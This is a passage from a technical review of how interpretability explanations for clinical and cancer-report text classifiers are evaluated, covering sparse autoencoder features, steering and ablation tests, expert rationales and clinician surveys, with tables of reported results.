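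The table gives averages over the four tasks for the smallest model, BERT, and then for the largest, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. "Label kept" is the sufficiency test, the share of texts whose label stays the same when the concepts replace *h*. "Label changed" is the ablation test, the share of texts whose label changes when one concept is removed. It counts only texts on which that concept is active, which is fairer to rare concepts. If a concept is active on 10 of 1,000 reports and removing it changes the label of 5, it scores 50 per cent instead of 0.5 per cent. "Similarity" uses a separate language model to measure how alike the texts that activate the same concept are.

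| Method | Label kept (%) | Label changed (%) | Similarity | Texts activating a concept (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICA | 99.5 / 93.6 | 2.5 / 3.7 | 0.01 / 0.04 | 100 / 100 |
| ConceptSHAP | 96.5 / 89.2 | 6.6 / 2.4 | 0.25 / 0.39 | 38 / 25 |
| HI-Concept | 99.3 / 98.3 | 29.7 / 7.3 | 0.18 / 0.10 | 39 / 61 |
| Ordinary autoencoder | 97.4 / 88.9 | 2.0 / 16.0 | 0.31 / 0.07 | 20 / 42 |
| ClassifSAE | 97.7 / 96.4 | 9.9 / 17.6 | 0.45 / 0.37 | 10 / 10 |

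ICA scores well on sufficiency because its concepts recover almost every BERT label, but all of them are active on every text, so a clinician could learn nothing from a list of the active ones. HI-Concept had the largest ablation effect in six of the seven models, as expected from its training, but its concepts group together texts that have less in common. Le Bail and colleagues conclude that current methods do not fully reconcile influence with interpretability. They also say that ClassifSAE had the highest similarity throughout, but ConceptSHAP's average is slightly higher for Llama.

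Even for ClassifSAE, removing one active concept left the label unchanged in more than 80 per cent of cases. A concept shown to a registrar would therefore usually be one that the label did not depend on, or that other concepts could replace.

The similarity score also has a weakness in pathology, where reports written on the same hospital form resemble each other, so the "hospital template" feature might score very well. No person judged the concepts in this comparison. None of the tasks was medical, and none had more than four categories. Twenty concepts are too few to have one for each of a registry's 69 primary sites.

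### Turning a feature up

In the invented example, steering "breast terms" from 0.5 to 2.5 lowers the probability of lung to 0.48 and changes the label to "breast", so the feature can control the label. But before steering, the feature was weak and pushed the prediction away from "lung", so it does not explain why the classifier returned "lung". A feature that was inactive in the report could also pass this test.

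Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, found a large gap between a feature's possible and actual effects. They studied two of Google's Gemma-2 models, using existing autoencoders and discharge notes from MIMIC-III. In each model, the feature that best predicted whether a patient was Black did so fairly well alone, with an AUC of 0.63 in the smaller model and 0.72 in the larger, although only 4.3 per cent of the notes mentioned race. The feature was active on "African American", but also on cocaine use, gunshot wounds and incarceration.

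The researchers then turned this feature up while the models read 500 summaries of hospital stays and judged whether each patient might become belligerent. The share of "yes" answers rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger. Turning up features for white patients changed the share by −1 and +9 points, respectively. None of the models' written explanations mentioned race as a reason, so in this experiment the feature revealed an influence that the explanations omitted.

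These are close to the largest effects the feature could have, because Ahsan and Wallace had tried a range of strengths on 100 other summaries and favoured those that produced many "yes" answers in fluent text. They also removed race features to find out how much these matter in ordinary use. In a simple task, the smaller model had to invent a patient with a history of cocaine abuse. It made the patient Black 88 per cent of the time. That share fell to 46 per cent without the feature and to 64 per cent with an instruction to avoid stereotypes.

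On more realistic tasks, removing the race features had very little effect. The models read a summary and judged the risk of a condition such as uterine fibroids, or read a case and decided whether the patient should get pain medication. Each text had two versions that differed only in the patient's race, and the models scored them significantly differently. Removing all seven or nine race features reduced the gap between the scores for "yes" and "no" by at most 2.9 per cent. Telling the model not to make assumptions based on race narrowed the racial difference in four of five comparisons and overcorrected in the fifth.

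Ahsan and Wallace suggest that in realistic notes the models spread race over many features and mix it with clinical concepts. A cancer-text classifier could do the same with a tumour site. For example, the evidence for lung cancer might be spread across features for smoking, lobectomy and TTF-1 as well as the feature called "lung cancer". Removing only that last feature would then have little effect, even if the classifier relied on evidence of the disease.

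*Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) found a more extreme case in a model that assessed mortgage applications. Steering showed that information about race affected the decisions, but an autoencoder analysis found no features that represented race. A clinician's screen built from autoencoder features could likewise omit something the classifier uses.

### A steering test that corrected nothing

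If features drive a prediction, adjusting them should be able to correct a wrong one. Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested this on clinical triage in *Interpretability without actionability*. They collected 400 short patient cases, and physicians agreed that 144 contained a hazard, such as a drug interaction or a risk of suicide. Qwen 2.5 7B, a general language model, missed 79 of the hazards. Yet a probe trained on the model's internal activity separated hazardous from benign cases with an AUC of 0.982.

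Basu and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on the model's middle layer and found 3,695 features associated with hazards. They set the 20 strongest features to their average level in correctly recognised hazards. They also adjusted concepts in Steerling-8B, a language model with a concept bottleneck of 33,732 medical concepts. In a further experiment on Qwen, they calculated the difference between the model's average internal activity for recognised hazards and for missed ones, then added it to the activity at the last token.

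| Intervention | Missed hazards corrected | Recognised hazards lost |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling, hazard concepts set to zero | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Steerling, random concepts set to zero | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Qwen, hazard features from the autoencoder | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Qwen, random features from the autoencoder | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Qwen, difference added at layer 22, strength 1 | 6 of 79 | 6 of 65 |
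| Qwen, difference added at layer 23, strength 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Qwen, difference added at layer 23, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

Basu and colleagues conclude that current methods correct a minority of errors at best. The Steerling result supports this well, because adjusting the hazard concepts did no better than adjusting random ones, and both did more harm than good. Oddly, the best of the simple settings for hazard concepts was to switch them off, which should make a hazard harder to recognise.

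The zeros for the autoencoder are harder to interpret. Neither the chosen features nor random ones changed any answers, and doubling the strength made no difference. The features may be irrelevant, or the intervention may have been too weak. The autoencoder was also poorly trained. Basu and colleagues used only 62,662 tokens, all from the 400 test cases, and an average of 1,455 features were active on each token, compared with a limit of 64 in CAST. The experiment shows that this autoencoder could not correct the model, but it provides little evidence about whether a well-trained one could.

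The strongest intervention corrected a quarter of the misses with little downside. But the researchers derived its direction from the same 144 hazards they tested it on, so it might do worse on new cases. At strength 1, a random direction corrected seven misses, while the chosen direction corrected five.

### Information that the model does not use

A defender of concept features can reply that a registrar needs to know when to distrust a classifier but doesn't need to steer it. A feature that cannot change the label may still contain correct information about the report, and could warn her that the label is wrong. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) proposes judging interpretability research by the concrete decisions and interventions it makes possible outside the field. By that standard, a warning that leads a registrar to read the full report would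 count, even if nobody can repair the model.

In the triage study, Basu and colleagues report a gap of 53 percentage points between what they call the model's internal knowledge and its output. They subtract the share of hazards found in the model's answers (45 per cent) from the probe's AUC (98 per cent), but the two measures are not comparable.

The probe's task may also have been easier than it appears. A single physician wrote half of the cases, and 132 of those 200 contained a hazard. The other half were real messages from patients' records, and only 12 of them contained one. A probe that only distinguished between the two halves would reach an AUC of about 0.83. Some of the 3,695 "hazard" features could likewise respond to the way this physician writes test cases. The probe scored above 0.83, so it probably detected real hazards as well, but its score on each half separately would be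 more informative.

A smaller study suggests how information can be present in a model but absent when it chooses an answer. Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, gave 60 triage cases to three language models, which answered either in free text or by choosing one of four letters. A probe using the features active on the patient's story distinguished emergencies from other cases with an AUC of 0.95 to 1.00 in both formats. But the medical features the researchers had identified were inactive at the token where the model chose its letter. In both Gemma models, features most active on the multiple-choice instructions accounted for over 91 per cent of the direct contributions to the letter scores.

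The calculation multiplies a feature's activity at the last token by its direct effect on each letter, so a feature that is inactive there automatically scores zero. Medical features could still have influenced the answer at earlier tokens, through attention, so this result does not show that the instructions decided it. The larger Gemma model chose an acceptable letter in 82 per cent of cases, so those features or other medical information must have had some influence. Fraile Navarro and colleagues also picked only three medical features per layer. They describe their results as correlates and leave open whether other clinical representations differ.

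The features a clinician sees depend on where in the text the screen collects them. A screen that collects them from the whole text will list the medical ones, making them look like the explanation for the answer, while one that collects them at the last token may list mostly features for the question format. A registrar could learn about the disease only from the first screen, but she should treat it as a second opinion on the report and not as the model's reasons.

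### The name on unseen text

None of the tests so far checks whether a feature's name is accurate. Researchers can remove feature 25396, the "-oma" feature, and measure the effect on the prediction without knowing whether the feature responds to tumours or to a suffix. To check the name, they need to test the feature on new texts, which should come from the setting where clinicians will see the name.

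Ahsan and Wallace found that feature names based on general text often did not fit discharge notes. Neuronpedia described one Gemma feature as "references to vehicle maintenance and repairs", but in the notes it was active on heart valve replacements. Another, labeled as being about highway development, was active on blood vessels and dialysis, apparently because both subjects involve a "bypass". A language model produced more sensible names when given the clinical-note examples that most strongly activated each feature. A registry that reused an existing autoencoder would have to repeat this naming step on pathology reports.

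A feature's name can also be accurate for one set of texts and wrong for another. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature labelled "mentions of living rooms or parlors". It identified English sentences containing "living room" with an AUC of at least 0.99. When the researchers translated the sentences into French, the AUC fell to 0.64, because the feature detected the English words for a living room and did not respond to the French phrase at all. A "colon cancer" feature might similarly miss the diagnosis in reports from a hospital that writes "ca. sigmoid".

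A feature can also classify text accurately when its label describes something else. One feature separated Italian places from others with an AUC of 0.989, but its label was "names of researchers and scientific authors". Another, labelled as mathematical or programming notation, classified news articles by topic with an AUC of about 0.99. Kantamneni and colleagues attribute this to the length of the texts. If one laboratory writes long reports and handles most of the breast cases, a feature for length could be mistaken for a feature for breast cancer.

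Checking feature names against new text would catch most of these mistakes. But a correct name shows only that the feature responds to what the name describes. The name "lung terms" would pass this check, even though the template accounts for more of the prediction than that feature does.

### Training the autoencoder again

The starting values of an autoencoder are random, so two training runs on the same model can produce different features. Sainsbury and colleagues trained theirs three times. They paired up features from different runs and counted a match if their directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 (1 means identical). At layer 6 of the model, only 21 per cent of features matched across all three runs. They compare this with the 30 per cent that Paulo and Belrose reported in 2025 for autoencoders trained on large language models.

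| Layer | Features that matched (%) |
|---|---|
| 0 (input) | 42.3 |
| 3 | 24.1 |
| 6 | 21.0 |
| 9 | 19.8 |

The model reads coded events and has only 14.5 million parameters, so the figure for a pathology classifier could differ. But if a registry retrained the autoencoder without changing the classifier, the same report could get the same label with a different explanation. Sainsbury and colleagues advise treating individual features as illustrations.

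A feature that appears in every run is not an accident of one run, but that does not make it medically meaningful. The most stable features were those at the input, where nearly half responded to a single event code. A feature that responds to a hospital's template would probably be just as stable, because the template looks the same every time. An unstable feature may still contain real information. For example, one run might divide lung cancer into adenocarcinoma and other types, while another divides it by lobe. Both descriptions could be accurate, but a registrar should not take either as the classifier's own way of dividing the disease.

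### Simple baselines

Features may pass all of these tests and still add nothing beyond a simpler method. Kantamneni and colleagues made the broadest comparison, using 113 yes-or-no datasets. They recorded the activity of Gemma-2-9B at the last token of each text. A sparse probe predicted the answer from the 16 or 128 autoencoder features whose average activity differed most between the "yes" and "no" texts. Ordinary probes, including logistic regression and small neural networks, used the model's activity directly.

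The researchers then simulated a practitioner who tries every method, picks the one with the best score on validation data and uses it on new texts. With plenty of balanced data, this practitioner picked a sparse probe for 14 of the 113 datasets and did slightly worse on average than one who had only ordinary probes. Sparse probes gave no overall advantage when examples were few or classes were uneven, and they tended to do worse when some labels were wrong or the new texts differed from the training texts.

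Three of the datasets come from a public collection of biomedical publications about thyroid, lung and colon cancer. The detailed results cover a random 60 of the 113 datasets, including the one for colon cancer. On that dataset, an ordinary probe separated the colon cancer documents from the rest perfectly (AUC 1.000), and six types of sparse probe scored between 0.981 and 1.000. The task is evidently too easy to distinguish the methods. Publications about colon cancer presumably mention the colon, and few would resemble a report on lung tissue that contains a colon tumour. On a harder dataset, about diseases of the digestive system, the autoencoder did slightly better, with 0.686 for the best sparse probe and 0.677 for the best ordinary probe.

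Kantamneni and colleagues also show that a weak baseline can make features look useful. When the sparse probes could use every token and ordinary probes only the last, the sparse probes did better on 19.6 per cent of datasets. That share fell to 8.7 per cent once the ordinary probes could also use every token.

The comparison does not test whether a model uses its features, and Kantamneni and colleagues call probing accuracy a proxy for usefulness. A registry might accept a slightly less accurate probe if staff could read its 16 inputs. Registrars need help finding wrong labels, and one of the paper's results suggests that readable features could provide it. A feature that responded to ungrammatical sentences repeatedly conflicted with the labels in a well-known grammar dataset, and many of those labels turned out to be wrong. On the mislabelled sentences, this single feature was more accurate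 than logistic regression, although the two were about equal overall. But the researchers relied on three language models to decide which labels were wrong, and logistic regression had also exposed the problem.

In hospital data, an even simpler method, counting the events in the record, can perform best. Sainsbury and colleagues predicted whether intensive care patients would die in hospital, using only the first 48 hours of their records. The table gives AUCs for the autoencoder's features, the model's full internal activity and the event count.

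| Data | Autoencoder features | Full activity | Event counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| eICU (208 hospitals) | 0.871 | 0.880 | 0.827 |
| MIMIC-IV | 0.836 | 0.914 | 0.864 |

On MIMIC-IV, the features lost so much information that counting events worked better. With complete records, the same features reached 0.997 and beat both alternatives, but those records include events that reveal the outcome, such as the withdrawal of treatment. A cancer-text study could make the same mistake by leaving the diagnosis line in the report, because a feature that copies the words "colonic origin" would seem to detect colon cancer very well.

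### Untrained networks

A network with random weights has learned nothing about cancer, so if it can match a trained classifier's score, that score is not evidence of what the classifier has learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues found that autoencoders trained on such networks also produce interpretable features (*Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, 2025, cited by Kantamneni and colleagues).

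Even a network with random weights gives each word its own pattern of numbers, so an autoencoder can pick out the pattern for "carcinoma" as a feature with a sensible name. The name would also be accurate on new reports, but it would describe the text rather than anything the network had learned about carcinoma.

Similar controls have weakened some of the evidence from clinical notes. In the odd-one-out test by Wu and colleagues, an encoder with random weights scored nearly as well as the main autoencoder. This control kept the trained language model, so it tested only whether the autoencoder's training mattered. A separate control that randomises the language model is needed to test whether the features reflect anything that model learned.

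A registry could easily run the second control by scrambling its classifier's weights, training an autoencoder on the scrambled classifier's activations and naming the features in the usual way. If a feature called "lung cancer" appears there too, and picks out lung cancer reports equally well, the name and its accuracy are not evidence that the real classifier recognises the disease. Ablating the feature in the real classifier would still be informative. The scrambled classifier's labels are close to guesses, so ablating the feature there could not show how the real one tells a lung tumour from a breast tumour.

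## Whether explanations look right to experts: annotated reasons, surveys and interviews

The tests described so far compare a feature with the classifier's output, while other studies compare an explanation with an expert's opinion. In these studies, a registrar marks the words that justify a label, or a clinician rates the model's explanation. Some researchers then treat a favourable opinion as evidence that the explanation is faithful or useful.

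### What agreement with an expert measures

Comparing an explanation with an expert's reason does not test whether the explanation shows how the model made its prediction. In the invented report on lung tissue, a registrar would probably underline "metastatic adenocarcinoma, consistent with colonic origin". A classifier could instead predict "colon" from the old colectomy in the history line, or from the report template of a hospital that mostly treats bowel cancer. If a separate program then highlighted the diagnosis line, the registrar would fully agree with the explanation, even though the classifier had not used that line.

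This can easily happen because pathology reports are repetitive. In the invented report, the history, the stains and the diagnosis line all point to the colon. An expert will usually cite the most conclusive of these, but a classifier can use whichever one it learned to recognise.

Average agreement also doesn't show how often an explanation looks right when the label is wrong. Suppose a classifier labels 90 of 100 reports correctly, and a registrar sees explanations from one of two hypothetical methods.

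| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Looks right, label correct (90 reports) | 86 | 72 |
| Looks right, label wrong (10 reports) | 9 | 3 |
| Looks right overall | 95 | 75 |

A survey would favour method A. But if the registrar accepts every label whose explanation looks right and reads the other reports in full, she misses nine errors with method A and three with method B, though she has to read 20 more reports in full with method B. To choose between the methods, a registry would need the figures in the middle row, and collecting them requires showing experts some wrong labels.

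### Reasons marked by cancer registry staff

The study of 69 primary sites mentioned at the start has the largest collection of expert reasons for cancer labels. In *Can Human Clinical Rationales Improve the Performance and Explainability*, Metzner, Gao and colleagues (2025) combined 128,649 pathology reports with 99,125 rationales, passages that specialists had highlighted to justify the primary site. The average rationale had 13.6 words and covered about 4 per cent of the report. Half of the prostate rationales used in training had only one or two words.

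The rationales come from routine quality control. A program codes a report automatically when its confidence in the site, laterality, histology and behaviour is high enough, and specialists review about a tenth of these reports. A specialist who disagrees with the automatic coding enters the correct diagnosis and highlights the text that supports it. By this description, every rationale comes from a report that an earlier classifier got wrong with high confidence, which is the kind of case where a registrar needs help.

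The counts fit this description poorly. Site rationales were available for 172,120 reports, or 11 per cent of the 1,572,346 in the wider pool. If the specialists reviewed that pool, they would have had to disagree with nearly every report they read. Perhaps they also highlighted text when they agreed.

Metzner and colleagues added each rationale to the training data as a separate short document with the same label as its report. They trained a plain Clinical-Longformer and a version with an extra attention step that scores words and phrases. As a control, they trained both versions with the same number of additional full reports instead of rationales. Macro-F1 in the table gives each primary site equal weight, however rare.

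| Training data | Plain model: accuracy | Plain model: macro-F1 | Extra attention: accuracy | Extra attention: macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 87,252 reports | 88.5% | 0.567 | 90.0% | 0.597 |
| The same, plus 96,679 rationales | 88.8% | 0.571 | 90.4% | 0.617 |
| The same, plus 96,679 more reports | 90.3% | 0.611 | 90.8% | 0.625 |

Rationales helped a little, but less than additional reports did. Metzner and colleagues therefore advise registries that want accuracy to focus their annotation on labelling new reports. This advice is well supported for the plain model but less so for the better one, where the difference is only 0.4 percentage points of accuracy and 0.008 of macro-F1. Several sites had fewer than ten test reports, and a change from 0 to 1 in one site's F1 would move macro-F1 by 0.014, more than that difference. The published confidence intervals for macro-F1 are only about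 0.006 either side because the formula treats the score as a simple proportion of all 22,012 test reports.

The advice also depends on how much extra time annotation takes. A specialist who is already reading a report to label it can highlight a passage in a few more seconds, and Metzner and colleagues agree with earlier work that collecting the label and the rationale together gives the most benefit for the effort.

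Adding small numbers of rationales did not reliably improve performance. With 100, 500 or 1,000 rationales for each of ten common sites, overall performance was mostly unchanged or slightly worse. For kidney cancer, the plain model's F1 was 0.521 without rationales, 0.522 with 100, 0.554 with 500 and 0.432 with 1,000.

Metzner and colleagues measured the quality of explanations on 2,446 test reports that had expert rationales. They checked how much the experts' passages overlapped with the top 10, 5 and 2 per cent of words by attention. Training on reports plus rationales gave the most overlap. Training on additional reports gave about as much overlap for the attention step that scores single words, but less for the step that scores phrases. The model trained on rationales alone had the least overlap, so training on only the right passages did not enable it to find them in a full report.

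Overlap was also higher when the classifier was right than when it was wrong. This is encouraging, because highlights tend to look less like an expert's reasons when there is an error to catch. But Metzner and colleagues measured overlap against rationales from specialists who had already settled on the right site. A registrar checking a new report has no such rationale to compare with the highlights, and the researchers did not ask registrars to use the highlights to find errors.

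### Deleting the expert's reason

Experts' passages can also serve in the kind of removal tests that researchers apply to features. Metzner and colleagues used two scores:

sufficiency = 1 − max(0, p_full − p_rationale)

comprehensiveness = max(0, p_full − p_rest)

Here p_full is the probability of the predicted label given the full report, p_rationale is its probability given the rationale alone, and p_rest is its probability given the report without the rationale. If these are 0.95, 0.90 and 0.93, sufficiency is 0.95 and comprehensiveness is 0.02. The rationale alone is enough to produce the label, but removing it from the report barely lowers the label's probability.

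The cancer rationales had similar sufficiency to rationales in earlier, non-clinical studies, but lower comprehensiveness. Sufficiency was a poor filter for training data. Dropping rationales that scored 0.2 or less raised the plain model's macro-F1 from 0.571 to 0.586, but a stricter cut-off of 0.817 lowered the other model's macro-F1 from 0.617 to 0.610.

Metzner and colleagues also trained models on the rationales alone and on reports with the rationales deleted.

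| Training text | Plain model: accuracy | Extra attention: accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Rationales only | 80.1% | 78.0% |
| Reports without the rationales | 88.1% | 90.0% |
| Full reports | 88.5% | 90.0% |

Deleting the experts' reasons from the training data barely changed accuracy, but macro-F1 fell by 0.014 to 0.018, so these passages may matter more for rare sites. Metzner and colleagues suggest that text experts find crucial may matter less to a model, and that models may rely on seemingly irrelevant text or accidental patterns in the data.

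Repetition could produce the same result without any such patterns. Removing "consistent with colonic origin" from the invented report still leaves the colectomy and the stain results. The models were also tested on full reports, so a model trained without the rationales could use the experts' passages during the test, and many of the words in those passages would have appeared in other reports it was trained on. The experiment shows that a classifier can learn the task without the experts' passages, but a classifier trained on full reports may still use them. The model trained on rationales learned from texts of about 14 words but was tested on reports of about 550, which probably explains part of its low score.

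The sufficiency and comprehensiveness scores may have a related weakness. Metzner and colleagues say they calculated the scores from the probabilities produced in this training experiment. If each probability came from a different model, the scores compare what three models learned rather than show what a single model uses.

One of their preliminary experiments shows how a model could learn to give convincing reasons separately from its decision. They trained the plain model to predict the primary site and, through a second output, to mark the words that belonged to the rationale. Accuracy stayed at 88.1 per cent and macro-F1 fell from 0.547 to 0.525. If this training works, the marked words will resemble a registrar's highlights because the model was trained to match them. But the site comes from the other output, so the marked words need not be the ones that determined it. ShifaMind, the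 hospital coding model, has the same problem with the concept scores it displays.

### Agreement about the concepts themselves

A feature name helps only if the model and the reader sort texts in roughly the same way. *ImmunoFOMO* (Sinha, Popescu and colleagues, 2025) compared language models with an oncology expert on 188 conference abstracts about immunotherapy for breast cancer, which are research summaries rather than patient reports. For each abstract, the expert chose the two most fitting of nine "hallmarks of immunotherapy". These hallmarks are broad concepts, such as systemic factors, that help to explain why a tumour responds to treatment or resists it.

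Ten models did the same task without training for it. Five small models of the BERT type chose the hallmark whose description was most similar to the abstract. Five larger models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, answered a written prompt. Sinha and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The small models agreed with the expert 31.5 per cent of the time, and the larger models 30.1 per cent. Kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was 0.11 for the small models and 0.129 for the larger ones. The small models' figures imply that chance alone would have produced about 23 per cent agreement.

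The researchers also had the models choose from 27 narrower categories or 177 keywords, and converted each answer to the broad hallmark it belonged to. The larger models did best with the 27 categories, reaching 33.1 per cent agreement and a kappa of 0.169. With the keywords, their agreement fell to 21.2 per cent, and 57 per cent of their answers were not on the list.

Sinha and colleagues conclude that small models are better at specific concepts and large ones at general concepts. But the expert labelled only the nine broad hallmarks, so the study cannot show whether a model identified the right specific concept. The study also used only one expert, and two oncologists might often disagree about which two hallmarks best fit an abstract. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that more annotators would help to explain the low agreement.

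The study compares the models' answers and does not examine their internal features. In the triage study by Basu and colleagues, a model's internal activity contained information about hazards that its answers missed, so a model that names the wrong hallmark could still have a feature for the right one. Even so, a registry should not assume that a feature called "systemic factors" picks out the texts an oncologist would file under that heading. Two or more experts would have to label the same texts to show how much experts normally disagree.

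### A neuropathologist and four slides

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptM3oE*, infer faithfulness directly from agreement. Their model sorts brain tumours in children and young adults into four groups. It uses images of tissue slides and a "cell graph", a map of how the cells are arranged, so it is not a cancer-text classifier. But some of its concepts come from text. GPT-4 scored five tissue concepts, such as necrosis, from the patients' pathology reports. Five more concepts are laboratory markers, such as the protein GFAP.

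For each tumour group, Wang and colleagues took one slide that the model had classified correctly and listed the five or six concepts that contributed most. An independent neuropathologist commented on them. The table shows how often the model's reading of a concept, such as "high" or "low", matched the expected reading.

| Tumour group | Matches | The neuropathologist's view of the concepts |
|---|---|---|
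| High-grade | 5 of 6 | All help to assign the tumour to this group |
| Low-grade | 6 of 6 | All fit what experts look for |
| Ependymoma | 4 of 6 | Reasonable, but not enough to justify the diagnosis |
| Non-glial | 5 of 5 | All relevant, though experts also use tissue shape and growth pattern |

Wang and colleagues say this supports the claim that their model's predictions are "clinically faithful, not merely accurate". The matches do suggest that the model identifies many concepts correctly, as it was trained to do. But faithfulness depends on whether the model used those concepts to make the diagnosis, and several details of the model give reason to doubt that it did.

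The list of top contributors comes from a formula that multiplies each number representing a concept by the sensitivity of the output to that number:

contribution = | Σ_i (∂y/∂c_i) c_i |

Here y is the score for a tumour group and c_i are the 16 numbers that represent one concept. The vertical bars remove the sign, so a concept that counted against the diagnosis can rank as highly as one that supported it. Mitotic activity, the amount of cell division, was one of the six top concepts on the high-grade slide. The report recorded a clearly raised count, but the model gave high mitotic activity a probability of 0.019. The ranking does not show whether this mistake pushed the model towards the right diagnosis or away from it. Wang and colleagues note that the formula does not measure the effect of removing a concept, and they leave such experiments to future work.

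The model also combines four internal pathways, each with its own concept scores. For high-grade and low-grade tumours, the cell-graph pathway received more than half of the total weight. But its scores for cellularity (how densely the cells are packed), mitotic activity and the marker ALK1 were close to chance or worse, so its "cellularity" score probably does not measure cellularity.

The 16 numbers for each concept can carry far more information than the single score a pathologist sees. When Wang and colleagues restricted a version of the model to the scores alone, its macro-F1 fell from 0.747 to 0.368. This resembles the leakage in concept bottleneck models, except that here the designers deliberately let the model bypass the scores.

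To show that the unrestricted version loses little information, they estimate that its concepts contain 12.3 to 14.2 nats (units of information) about the tumour group. These estimates cannot be right, because the tumour group has four possible values, so the concepts can contain at most ln 4, or about 1.4 nats, of information about it.

The neuropathologist's comments, such as "All five concepts are pertinent", seem to be responses to the model's list, and it is easier to find a list reasonable than to come up with the same reasons independently. The choice of slides also limits the case study. All four were labelled correctly, although the model with both kinds of concept got about one slide in six wrong. If the concepts looked just as reasonable on misclassified slides, they would not help catch the errors.

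### Highlighted words and an absent pathologist

In the 2025 paper *Evaluating Clinical BERT for Multiclass Pathology Report Classification with Interpretability*, Kulsoom, Bendechache and Glavin fine-tuned a medical version of BERT to distinguish 32 cancer types, using 9,523 pathology reports from The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public research collection. They explained the model's labels with the word-scoring method LIME.

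For each report, LIME made 1,000 copies with random words missing and recorded the classifier's probabilities. It then fitted a simple formula to the results:

g(z) = w_0 + Σ_i w_i z_i

Here z_i is 1 if word i is in the copy and 0 otherwise, and copies closer to the original count more. The number w_i is the word's score. LIME queries the classifier, so its highlights are linked to the prediction, unlike an expert's. But the formula can only add up the separate effects of words. Suppose a classifier gives "colon" a probability of 0.9 if the report contains "colonic" or "CDX2", and 0.1 if it contains neither. If every combination counts equally, each word gets a score of 0.4, although deleting only one from a report that contains both would not change the probability.

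Kulsoom and colleagues state in their abstract that the framework enables pathologists to check the model's output against established diagnostic criteria. They applied LIME to 20 correctly classified and 20 misclassified reports and ranked the words by influence, but in the method they describe, no pathologist reads the explanations or decides whether to accept a label. The claim is therefore a proposal for how pathologists might use the system. The 20 misclassified reports would be good material for testing it, since most studies of expert opinion show experts few model errors or none.

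Pathologists in such a test would also need to know that the classifier reads at most 512 tokens, while the registry reports used by Metzner and colleagues average about 1,000. If the diagnosis comes near the end of a long report, a pathologist might wonder why LIME did not highlight it, without knowing that the classifier never received it.

### What clinicians prefer

Hou and Wang (2025), in *Explainable AI for Clinical Outcome Prediction*, surveyed 32 people in the United States, recruited through the freelance platform Upwork. About 78 per cent were nurses and 9 per cent were physicians. They evaluated four types of explanation for a model that uses a patient's admission note to predict whether the patient will die in hospital. Each participant saw and rated one example of each type, then ranked all four types.

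| Explanation | What the clinician saw | Ranked first by | Reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free text | Three reasons for the predicted outcome and three against, written by GPT-4 | 15 | Easiest to understand and most reasonable |
| LIME | Influential words, with darker shading for stronger influence | 12 | 14 participants said the words matched their own thinking |
| Similar patients | Three earlier patients with the predicted outcome | At most 5 | Helped with trust, but least preferred for clinical use |
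| Attention | The 30 per cent of words with the most attention | 0 | 21 participants said the words had little to do with the outcome |

Clinicians liked LIME because the shading made important words easy to find. One was glad to see "intubated" and "unresponsive" highlighted, and another approved of the weight given to the patient's age. Some complained that LIME highlighted the same word repeatedly or picked words from irrelevant parts of the note. The attention highlights included words such as "of" and "with", which one participant called "random".

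The most popular explanation had the weakest connection to the prediction, because GPT-4 was given the note and the predicted outcome but not the workings of the model that made the prediction. If that model had predicted death because of a formatting artefact, GPT-4 could still have written three sensible reasons about the patient's age and breathing. Hou and Wang note that researchers question the fidelity of explanations from a separate model, and they included attention as an explanation method partly for that reason.

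Attention comes from the predicting model itself, but researchers dispute how well it explains predictions. The strange highlights could still reflect real information, like the "and" in Wu and colleagues' study of hospital codes. But a clinician who sees only the word cannot know this and will reasonably find the highlight useless.

Free text could still be useful if the hospital did not present it as the model's reasons. Three reasons against a prediction might prompt a clinician to reconsider it, much as a colleague's comments would.

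The survey measured how clinicians felt about the explanations. Eighteen participants agreed that free text increased their confidence, compared with 12 for LIME. Greater confidence is good only if it is justified. The model was right for about 87.9 per cent of test patients, whereas predicting survival for everyone would have been right for 89.6 per cent but would have missed every death. Hou and Wang also checked the examples beforehand for obviously incorrect or irrelevant information. This is a fair way to compare formats, but it means the survey can't show how often each method produces a bad explanation or whether clinicians would notice.

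The same caution applies to claims about saving time. Of the 15 clinicians who ranked free text first, two-thirds thought it would save considerable or significant time, and three-quarters of the 12 who preferred LIME thought the same of LIME. Each group was estimating the benefit of its own favourite, and only an experiment that measures clinicians' decisions could show whether they work faster or catch more errors.

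It is still worth asking clinicians what they prefer, because an explanation that no clinician will read cannot help, however faithful it is. Their comments can also reveal practical problems before a registry pays for a larger study. Shading 30 per cent of an average Kentucky report would highlight about 130 words, and showing three similar cases would add three more reports to read. A registrar who can read the original in two minutes would probably ignore both. Yet the clinicians in the survey generally wanted to see more highlights, patients and reasons, so a registry would have to find out whether its staff still want them when they have a backlog of reports.

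Clinicians' preferences can guide the form of an explanation, while computational tests determine its content. The popularity of free text suggests that clinicians might prefer a sentence to a list of feature names. If ablation showed that the label "lung" for the invented report depended mainly on the specimen line, the screen could show "This label depends mostly on the specimen line. Removing the diagnosis line hardly changes it." A registrar would then know which line to read.

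## Experiments on decisions made with concept explanations

Few experiments have counted how many wrong labels people accept when they see concepts, and the clinicians in them mostly looked at images. There seems to be no published trial in which clinicians made decisions after seeing sparse autoencoder features from a text model, although a small or very recent one may exist. The closest evidence comes from members of the public sorting emails and bird photographs, and from dermatologists diagnosing melanoma.

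### Emails and sparrows

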